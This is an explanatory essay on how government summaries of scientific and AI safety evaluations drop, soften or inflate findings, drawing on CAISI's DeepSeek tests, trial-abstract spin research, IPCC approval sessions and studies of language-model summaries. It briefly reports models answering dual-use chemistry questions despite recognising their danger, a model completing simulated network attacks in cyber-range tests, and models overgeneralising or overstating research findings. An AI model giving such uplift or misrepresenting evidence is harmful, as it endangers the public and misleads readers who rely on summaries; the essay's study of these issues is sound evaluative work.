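# The integrity of government summaries of scientific evaluations

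## How an evaluation becomes a public summary

Governments pay for a lot of scientific testing of drugs, chemicals, drinking water and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. The results usually appear in two forms. The underlying report is the full scientific account, with methods, results and limits. The public summary is the shorter text that a government releases about the same evaluation, which may be an executive summary, a summary for policymakers, a web post or a press release. There are several rounds of review between the two, and somebody can change the text in each round.

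The integrity of a summary depends on whether it conveys the evaluation's findings. A finding is one checkable statement of a result, with its size, the conditions under which it holds and how certain the scientists said it was. "The filter removed 90% of the lead from cold water in a test of twelve units" is a finding, but "The filter works well" is too vague to check.

In September 2025 a US government centre compared AI models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. The government published both a full report and several shorter versions, so the evaluation shows fairly well how test results become a press release.

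### AI safety evaluations and the bodies that run them

An AI safety evaluation measures what a model can do that might cause harm, and how well its safeguards hold when a user tries to get past them. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem measures "uplift", which is how much a model helps a novice beyond what they already know. It also reports that the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% of the questions right, and that models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a dangerous use.

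The US centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it tested DeepSeek. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

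CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models and publishes reports on them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### From test results to press release

Analysts write the first account of an evaluation. CAISI's staff ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic) through 19 benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. The report's drafters then have to decide what each score means. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST now distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

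If a model answers 67% of 600 questions correctly, that figure is a count for those 600 but an uncertain estimate for all questions of the kind. If the 600 were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 63% to 71%. An editor who later deletes the interval changes the finding, even though the 67% is still correct. The analysts' stage leaves the most detailed record of any stage, consisting of raw model outputs, scoring code and successive drafts.

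Scientific review comes next. At NIST, a manuscript typically goes to five readers: the group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the Editorial Review Board. They consider, among other things, whether the data support the conclusions. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. An internal system shows who the reviewers are and where the manuscript stands.

NIST prescribes this route for manuscripts going to a publisher, and a CAISI evaluation that NIST posts on its own website might not follow it. Under the same rules, authors should avoid product names where they can, which is hardly possible in a comparison of DeepSeek with GPT-5. NIST has also changed its review policy, so anyone reconstructing the review of a particular report needs the rules in force at the time. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung,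 Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a staff survey about the changes.

A draft must then pass clearance, a review by managers, other agencies or political appointees, before release. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distinguishes clearance within one chain of supervision from "cross-clearance", in which another part of the agency must also agree. *Transforming the Process of Scientific Manuscript Development and Review at CDC*, by Zhu, Ortega and colleagues, reports on 2,519 journal manuscripts that entered the agency's electronic log, eClearance, in the year to July 2021. The median clearance time was 22 business days. Half the manuscripts had six or more reviewers one after another (the maximum was 20), and half went back to their authors at least twice. Reviewers checked both the science and whether the conclusions fitted the CDC's policies and positions.

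A log like eClearance is very useful to anyone who later wants to know who handled a text, but it is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues note that the CDC's emergency operations centre and its occupational safety institute did not use it. When the agency began pressing for faster clearance in 2022, some units reviewed texts offline to keep their recorded clearance times down.

At the Department of Commerce, the approvals that a text needs depend on how officials classify it. Under the department's *Public Communications* (2008), an order still in force, a "fundamental research communication" needs approval only from the head of the unit or a delegate, who may not refuse it because of the policy, budget or management implications of the research. A text that itself includes matters of policy, budget or management loses this protection. The employee's immediate supervisor decides which kind of text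 it is, so one person's reading of a paragraph can determine whether the text is protected. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, objected that the department had not defined "policy", "budget" or "management" and had kept all appeals within the department.

News releases never count as research communications, and communications staff take over the writing of them. The department's Office of Public Affairs, which is part of the Secretary's office, decides whether to issue a release nationwide, and public affairs staff coordinate the final wording with the unit where the text began. They may help with presentation, style and logistics, but they may not alter the substance of the science "in any way".

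That line is hard to enforce, because the order of information is a matter of presentation but also affects what readers take away. NIST's press release on the DeepSeek tests, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in its second paragraph, well above the key findings: "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Putting the quotation there did not require changing any numbers. NIST's information quality standards treat presentation and substance as the two elements of objectivity.

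The department's order does not require anyone to log edits at this stage, so the record is mostly e-mails and tracked changes. A scientist who thinks an edit has made an official text less accurate can appeal in writing within 45 days, identifying the inaccuracy and the person who caused it. The appeal and the ruling then become part of the record.

The last stage is release. The published text may be the only record that everybody can see, but NIST also posts drafts of some technical publications for public comment. Such a draft can serve as a reference text, meaning the draft or full report that a reader compares with the public summary. Published pages can also change, so it is worth saving a copy on the day of release. NIST released its DeepSeek announcement on 30 September 2025 and updated it on 20 November, without noting on the page what had changed.

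### Why the short text carries so much weight

Most readers probably see only the summary, though this is inferred from how such texts circulate, not measured. For example, NIST also announced its DeepSeek evaluation in an e-mail bulletin that contained only the headline, one sentence and a link. In that sentence, NIST said that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, without giving any figures, benchmarks or limitations of the evaluation.

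Within days, the evaluation had reached Congress. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would bring more bipartisan support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

The finding on cost lost some of its conditions as it was summarized and reported. NIST said in its release that one US reference model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, costs 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model to reach a similar level across 13 benchmarks. The heading above that sentence was broader, saying that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, then reported that DeepSeek models cost 35% *more* than a comparable American model. If the US model costs 35% less, the DeepSeek model actually costs about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). In the same article,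 MeriTalk reported a gap of over 20% in software engineering and cyber tasks as a 20% gap in solving tasks generally.

MeriTalk reported caveats that NIST had left out of the release. In the full report, CAISI's analysts wrote that including a model did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general", and that their measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Anyone who read only the release saw the Secretary's word "dominates" without either caveat. The omission made the findings look firmer than they did in the full report, so it is important to watch for summaries that overstate results as well as those that play them down. It doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, because press releases are short and caveats are often cut first.

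### How findings get lost

Findings are omitted or understated in four distinct ways. The examples are invented and all concern a government test of a household water filter that removed 90% of the lead from cold water but only 40% from hot water.

- *Omission*: a finding in the underlying report or draft does not appear in the public summary. The press release gives the 90% figure and leaves out hot water.
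- *Softening*: a change keeps the finding but lowers its size, certainty, prominence or specificity. "Removed only 40% of the lead from hot water" becomes "performance may vary with temperature".
- *Withholding*: officials delay, cancel or keep confidential a whole report or a marked part of it. The ministry receives the filter report in March and never publishes it.
- *Disclosed redaction*: the published text itself announces a removal, with the kind of matter removed and the reason. A gap in the report carries the note "resin formula removed: manufacturer's trade secret".

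Softening is the hardest of these to spot from outside because the summary still mentions the subject. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a long dispute of this kind over its study of fracking and drinking water. Withholding is easier to notice if people know the report exists. They did in June 2026, when Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes. A disclosed redaction does the least damage to trust because readers know what to ask for.

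### Good reasons to change a draft, and a bad one

Most changes to a draft are proper, and many improve it. A reviewer may find an error in the analysis. A summary must leave out most of the report's detail, and sentences that only a specialist can follow need rewriting. Some material should not be public at all, such as a trial participant's medical details, a company's trade secrets, or instructions that would help an attacker.

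The last two reasons apply strongly to AI evaluations. Developers often give models to CAISI with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards reported, and some testing can take place in classified settings. A full transcript from such a test might amount to a set of instructions. Test questions can need protection too. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the company held back DualChem's data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. CAISI likewise kept PortBench, one of its programming benchmarks, private.

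The illegitimate reason for an edit is that somebody finds the result unwelcome. It may embarrass a minister, hurt an industry or weaken the case for a policy. Officials seldom give this reason in writing, and they can usually cite one of the legitimate reasons instead.

For this reason, the text alone often cannot show why a finding was removed. Suppose the 40% figure for hot water appears in the draft but not in the release. A reviewer may have found a faulty thermometer, an editor may have had to fit the summary on one page, or someone may have cut the figure because the minister had already promised the filters to schools. The released text would be identical in each case. Comparing the two versions shows that the finding was dropped, and roughly when, but learning why requires reading the comments or e-mails, or asking the people involved.

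Governments tend to withhold those. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the EPA assessed the health risks of chemicals. Other federal agencies commented on the EPA's drafts in two rounds of review. The White House budget office treated the comments as internal documents that might not be made public, even though regulation based on the assessments could affect some of the commenting agencies. An outsider could see that a draft had changed but could not tell whether the change corrected the science or protected an agency's interests. The EPA altered the process the following year and began to publish such comments. The Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases OMB Comments on Chemical Studies* found on an initial reading that the first four, all from the budget office, appeared to keep to scientific matters.

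The same difficulty arises under formal misconduct rules. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), in force since August 2026, defines falsification to include omitting results so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately, but excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An official who cut a finding can say they thought it was weak and, if the full report is public, that the research record is intact. The department's wider definition of scientific integrity covers honesty in communicating science, which should apply to press releases. But a complaint to the department's integrity officer needs more than two versions of a paragraph. The order calls for a statement of facts, a list of supporting documents and the names of any witnesses.

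## Drafting a summary that keeps the findings

Drafting a summary should start with a list of findings that the scientists write before anyone edits the text, which makes it easier to complain if a finding is later left out. The drafters then rank the findings by a rule they set before the results came in, and include each one with its size and conditions. They also state what the scientists did not test, and cite the part of the underlying report that supports each sentence.

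The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is short enough to practise on. UK AISI had tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, could break into computer systems. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of data. Others were "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A drafter could list these main findings:

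- Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks (an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens, the units of text a model processes).
- It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.
- It got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.
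- It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems.
- Its results on the ranges were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

Each entry keeps the test conditions and the denominator of any rate. A reader who sees "3 of 10" knows the test was small, whereas "30%" could come from ten attempts or ten thousand.

The list should also cover what the institute did not test. Its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also warned against reading much into the failure on Cooling Tower, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Limits like these should go next to the results they qualify, because an editor who is short of space could delete them all if they were collected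 in a last paragraph.

### Ranking the findings before the results are in

An official could open the summary with the 73% to alarm readers, or with Cooling Tower to reassure them, without writing anything false. Drafters can remove most of this freedom by fixing a ranking rule in advance. For example, if the rule is to lead with the corporate network attack, that test comes first even if the model fails every attempt.

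Medicine already has a rule of this kind. Before running a clinical trial, researchers name a primary outcome, the measure on which they will judge the treatment. If the treatment shows no statistically significant benefit on that measure, they may be tempted to write about something else. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) calls this "spin" and defines it as reporting strategies that, "whatever their motive", highlight a benefit despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or distract the reader from the nonsignificant result.

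Their categories describe how authors handle the disappointing result. Some focus on a different result that was statistically significant, such as a secondary outcome, a finding in a subgroup of patients or a change within one group over time. Others treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. Still others claim or emphasise a benefit anyway.

Boutron and colleagues examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006. Two readers appraised the 72 that had a nonsignificant result for a clear primary outcome. They found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%), and 17 of those conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. Thirteen articles had spin in the title.

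Later surveys have found the same practices in other fields. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%), and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 (78%). All these figures are shares of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, so they don't show how common spin is in trials generally. In the results sections of the dentistry abstracts, the most common form of spin was reporting a significant improvement within a group, although a controlled trial is meant to compare groups.

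The words "whatever their motive" make the definition useful for government summaries, where motives are hard to establish. If the ranking rule is on file, a reader can check whether the summary begins with the finding the rule ranks first, without guessing what anyone intended.

There is less evidence on whether spin changes what readers believe. Only two of the 35 reports in a 2017 systematic review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, looked at its effect on readers. One was a randomised trial by Boutron's group, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). The researchers took published abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, who did not know the hypothesis, to assess an abstract, half with spin and half without.

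Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. As a group, they seem to have noticed a problem with the trial and still thought more highly of the treatment.

This effect is small, and the interval comes close to zero. But the participants had published or run trials, or reviewed grant applications, so they were presumably harder to mislead than most readers of a government press release. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, later tested patients and caregivers on news stories and again found that spin made treatments look more beneficial.

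### Saying how certain a finding is

Editors can easily lose a finding's degree of certainty because it is expressed in ordinary words. Calibrated language is a fixed set of such words, each with a stated meaning. The best-known example is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The IPCC also uses a separate scale of "confidence", from very low to very high, to describe the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees.

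Changing "very likely" to "likely" softens a finding, even if the editor only means to improve the style. Under the IPCC's definitions, the change lowers the minimum probability from 90% to 66%.

The definitions work less well on readers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave IPCC sentences to members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. An earlier experiment by Budescu's group found that people misread the terms even when they could look up the official definitions. Readers did better when the range appeared next to the word, as in "very likely (at least 90%)". A drafter should therefore print the number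 every time instead of relying on a key at the front of the document.

All this precision can make a summary harder to read. Amelung, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, cite an analysis in which the IPCC's summaries for policymakers were even harder to read than scientific papers. One of them had been a lead author for the IPCC, and they blame much of the problem on the rounds of comments, in which authors resort to vague statements that nobody will object to. They also argue that decision-makers act on the gist of a text rather than its exact figures. Their paper is an opinion article, and they concede that nobody yet knows how the poor readability affects understanding. Still, if they are right about the gist, it would be better for a summary to report fewer findings and keep the conditions on each.

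### Tying each sentence to the report

IPCC authors end the statements in a summary for policymakers with references, in curly brackets, to the supporting chapters and sections of the underlying report. A reader who doubts a statement can look up its basis, and an editor who wants to change it can see what the new wording has to agree with.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose three measures for references of this kind. They wrote about machine-made summaries, but the measures suit any summary. *Coverage* is the share of claims that have a reference. *Depth* is the effort it takes to get from the claim to the supporting passage, so a link to a forty-page report scores badly. *Warrant* is whether the passage supports the claim. A summary can score well on coverage but badly on warrant. They cite a test of 14 language models that searched for and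 cited sources on their own. More than 94% of the links worked, but the source supported the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time.

They also give a simple model of how short a summary can safely be. The value of a summary of length L is V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the text at all, and C is the attention it takes to read. As a summary gets shorter, C falls and the value rises at first. Below some length, however, the text no longer contains the conditions that make its claims valid, so U drops towards zero and the value falls too.

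Spitale and Germani did not fit their model to data, so a drafter can't use it to work out how many words to write. But it does show that the safe length depends on how the summary will be used. One sentence about The Last Ones might be enough for a minister deciding whether to ask for a briefing, but not for one deciding whether to restrict the model that was tested. References help because readers can use them to find conditions the summary leaves out.

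Numbers also need checking against the source, because copying can introduce errors. In the University of Oxford's repository, the abstract of the 2014 spin trial gives the 95% interval for the rigour rating as −1.13 to 0.05. That interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with the reported P value of 0.034. The estimate of −0.59 is exactly halfway between −1.13 and −0.05, so somebody almost certainly dropped a minus sign. The 2017 systematic review repeats the faulty interval.

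### Summaries written by language models

A language model can draft a summary in seconds, but the draft may broaden the original findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the most detailed study of this problem, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity and writing about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

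In one case, the source study found that either of two once-weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

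DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models stayed closest to the originals and did not differ from them significantly. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%. The test is strict because it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an error, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask whether the broader claim might be justified.

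They also compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the machine summaries. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and Spitale and Germani repeat the phrase, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If, say, 30% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the machine summaries at about 68%, a little over twice as many. An abstract can exaggerate a finding even when the paper is about exaggeration, which is a good reason to carry over the statistic itself.

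It isn't clear that newer models do better. Most of the newer models in the 2025 study did worse than the older ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models. The closest recent work, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested seven systems that write reports from many sources. For each conclusion, one software agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. An automated judge then scored the conclusion for overstatement, from 1 (none) to 5.

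A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The exact percentages depend on the judge, and combining many sources is harder than summarising one paper, so they can't be compared with those of Peters and Chin-Yee. They do show that the problem persists in the newest models. The developers' ranking has also changed since 2025, so advice to prefer one company's models may soon be out of date.

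People can miss these errors because the text reads well. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had human raters compare human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent. A manager who approves a draft because it flows well is judging it on the quality where these models are strongest.

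Machine drafts also leave things out. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of policy briefs, includes one that GPT-4o wrote about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' brief gave the key quantities, an additional 0.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050, but GPT-4o's described the problem only in general terms. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on machine summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than invented information. But in *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) found that unsupported claims were the main failure in 1,800 summaries of clinical trials.

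The drafter therefore has to compare every sentence in the draft with the report, and every finding on the list with the draft. Software can help to find findings the draft has left out, but it shouldn't be the only check.

Words that express certainty need particular care. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models hedged too little and reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites an experiment in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe, which is worrying for summaries of tests on dangerous capabilities.

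The part of a report that the model reads also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and one publisher, but *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* cites a test in which 22 models were more susceptible to spin than humans. An official who wants a machine draft should give the model the body of the report without the executive summary.

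### One result in four sentences

The result for The Last Ones could reach the public in any of these forms.

| Version | Sentence | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview, told to attack and given network access, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network without active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 11% to 60%). {Cyber range results}" | The average of 22 steps, the token budget and the comparison with other models |
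| Softened | "Claude Mythos Preview showed some ability to carry out steps of a simulated network attack." | The fact that it ever finished, how often, and how long the attack was |
| Inflated | "Claude Mythos Preview can take over corporate networks on its own." | The seven failures, the simulation, the missing defenders, and the instructions and access it was given |
| Omitted | "Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges." | The whole network attack |

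The softened sentence is hard to challenge because it is true. The inflated one is a present-tense claim with no quantity, the form that Peters and Chin-Yee counted most often. Its main problem is the missing conditions, not the tense. The AI Security Institute's own conclusion is also general and in the present tense, but it keeps the conditions: the model "is at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone has gained access to the network.

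The institute gave no interval for 3 of 10. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95%, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 10, the Wilson interval is 10.8% to 60.3%. The simpler standard-error method, which is adequate for 600 chemistry questions, would give about 2% to 58%. That method fails when a model never succeeds, because its interval for 0 of 10 has zero width. The Wilson interval for 0 of 10 extends to 28%, so a summary should not say that a model "cannot" do a task because it failed ten times. Both methods assume that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither accounts for the difference between a simulation and a real company.

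The faithful sentence gives the model's version because the result soon changed. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 when the AI Security Institute tested it. The Wilson interval for 6 of 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps considerably with the earlier interval, so the counts for The Last Ones alone would not prove that the newer checkpoint was better. The first success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was. A summary that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would leave readers with two success rates for what looked like the same model and an outdated claim about Cooling Tower.

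## Who may change the text during review and approval

Anyone with the power to change the text can still remove numbers and conditions that the draft included. Suppose a ministry dislikes the 40% figure for hot water in the invented filter test. If the ministry publishes the summary itself, its managers can cut the figure, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. An audit office that publishes the summary can keep the figure even if the ministry complains.

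The table compares four ways of arranging the review.

| Arrangement | Who can alter a finding | What trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit office | The auditors | The audited agency's written comments, in the report itself |
| Expert report on which governments comment | The expert authors | None in public, unless the authors release the comments |
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments by consensus, in consultation with the authors | The full report, the collated review comments and public accounts of the plenary |
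| Clearance inside a US agency | Supervisors, other offices and political appointees | Logs, e-mails and tracked changes, mostly internal |

### Reports whose authors keep the last word

The GAO, which examined the EPA's chemical assessments in 2008, controls the text of its own reports. It sends a draft to the agency it has audited and normally prints the agency's written reply as an appendix, with its own answer to the objections. Agencies also send technical comments on points of detail, but the GAO usually notes only that it incorporated them as appropriate. If one of those comments changed "only 40%" to "less", few readers would know, although the auditors would have had to agree to the change.

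The *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys research on the risks of AI, also leaves the text to its authors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and about 30 governments and several international organisations nominated people to a panel that advised on the drafts. The first full edition, from January 2025, states that the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The 2026 edition kept that arrangement, under which a government can object to a finding but can't remove it.

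This arrangement does not require the authors to publish the comments, though. If they soften a sentence to placate a panel member, outsiders have no more evidence of it than they would of an edit made inside a ministry. Governments can also ignore the text more easily later because they never approved it.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC gives governments far more power over the text, in the hope that they will accept its contents. De Pryck observed IPCC plenary meetings from 2014 to 2022, and notes in *Governmental Approval* that few other international institutions give member states such control over their output. The procedure has five steps.

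1. Governments approve an outline of the report, with chapter titles and indicative bullet points. Some already try to keep subjects out at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed the term "fossil fuel".
2. The authors write the chapters on their own. Experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second.
3. A smaller team, usually two authors from each chapter, drafts the summary for policymakers. Governments comment on it before the meeting, and the team has roughly two weeks to redraft.
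4. Delegates go through the summary line by line, usually for a week, with authors on the podium to answer them. They edit the draft in tracked changes.
5. Governments then accept the full report as a whole, without discussing its individual lines.

A sentence in step 4 passes if nobody asks to speak. If delegates object, they first debate it with the authors in the plenary. If only a few still object, the chair usually sends them to a "huddle", an informal meeting at the back of the room or in a corridor. A wider disagreement goes to a "contact group", a formal meeting that a delegate from a developed country and another from a developing country chair together. Whatever the smaller meeting agrees then returns to the plenary.

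When no compromise fits the authors' position, the rules allow the summary to record the differing views, for instance in a footnote. Governments rarely want their names in the summary, so they tend to ask for a note in the minutes instead. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the meeting's report state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Governments can also agree to delete the disputed sentence.

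The main protection for the science is that the summary must agree with the underlying report. According to the IPCC, the authors take part in the session to ensure that any change is consistent with the report and scientifically robust. A delegate therefore couldn't change the 40% for hot water to 60%.

But the rule does little to prevent omissions, because leaving out a sentence doesn't contradict the underlying report. It also does little to prevent softening, because "performance may vary with temperature" is consistent with the 40% figure. Hannah Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, finds that the report limits what delegates can rewrite but doesn't always stop them from making sentences vaguer or removing them.

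Once governments have approved the summary, the IPCC may also change the full report where the two disagree, and it must identify those changes in writing. Anyone using the full report as a reference text should check those changes first, since they may have brought it closer to the summary.

The authors have some informal power too. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a change without their consent. She retells an account by John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, which combines the work of the IPCC's three working groups. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day. The threat worked because a mass resignation would have been public and embarrassing. A scientist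 who threatens to resign over a press release has much less bargaining power.

Some governments have more influence than others during approval. They often receive the final draft only a day before the session, sometimes only an hour, and small delegations may not have the staff to check it against a full report of more than a thousand pages. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, 6 of 19 developing countries and economies in transition (32%) had not reviewed any of the reports from two assessment rounds, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Hughes suspects the true share among developing countries is higher because so few replied.

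De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some give the authors a useful "reality check", so it would be wrong to treat every comment as interference. Approval also makes the text harder for governments to disown. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, traces part of the IPCC's authority to the sense of ownership that governments get from approving each line.

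### The country groupings of 2014

The best-known dispute over this procedure took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary from Working Group III, the part of the IPCC that assesses ways of cutting emissions. Delegates removed the draft's figures that grouped countries by region or income. They also argued over a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been, under which only developed countries had taken on emission targets.

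The timing mattered because governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a central question was how much each country should do. A chart of recent emissions by income group draws attention to fast-growing middle-income countries such as China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws it to Europe and the United States, though both charts can be accurate.

Governments' written comments on the final draft show the positions they brought to Berlin. The IPCC removed most country names when it collated the comments, so Hughes matched them to the two camps by their content. In one comment on the developed countries' side, a government rejected the statement that those countries "bear much of the causal responsibility" for climate change, putting their share of cumulative emissions from 1850 to 2010 at 52% and the developing countries' at 48%. In another, a government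 wanted to delete a statement that emissions per person were "markedly higher" in the developed group.

China, which is named in the collated comments, complained that the draft showed recent emissions selectively and left out emissions per person. Another comment from the developing countries' side was a request to delete a phrase about how fast those countries' emissions had grown.

The same emissions measurements can give very different impressions depending on how they are presented. Developed countries account for 52% of cumulative emissions and the rest of the world for 48%, a nearly even split. But if developed countries have about a fifth of the world's people, their cumulative emissions per head of today's population are about 4.3 times as high as those of the rest of the world (52/20 divided by 48/80).

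In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three short articles about the dispute, all by people who had worked on the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regarded the deletions as a real loss, saying that diplomats had removed accurate and useful information because it was inconvenient. They wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and to the technical summary, a longer digest that governments don't approve line by line. Other authors complained that the text had become a summary *by* policymakers.

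Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha put more weight on the politics of the data. They called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue", because it was linked to national commitments under the new agreement. In their view, an author's choice of grouping already has political consequences, and a government that objects to it is not necessarily disputing the facts. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx, who had run its support unit, defended cooperation between scientists and governments, whom they compared to mapmakers and navigators.

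Dubash and his colleagues are right that the draft's grouping was one accurate choice among several. But if the figures were one-sided, the obvious remedy was to add a second chart next to the first. Deleting them left readers of the summary with neither chart, a loss whichever grouping they preferred.

The loss was also mild by the standards of government secrecy. The groupings were omitted from the summary but remained in the full report, so anyone could compare the two documents and see what was missing. But readers could not have learned from the summary alone that a dispute had taken place, because an approved summary doesn't show who argued for what.

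### The 2023 Synthesis Report session

Nine years later, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the next Synthesis Report. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) covers the plenary debates and names the countries that asked for each change, which is an unusually good record for government editing.

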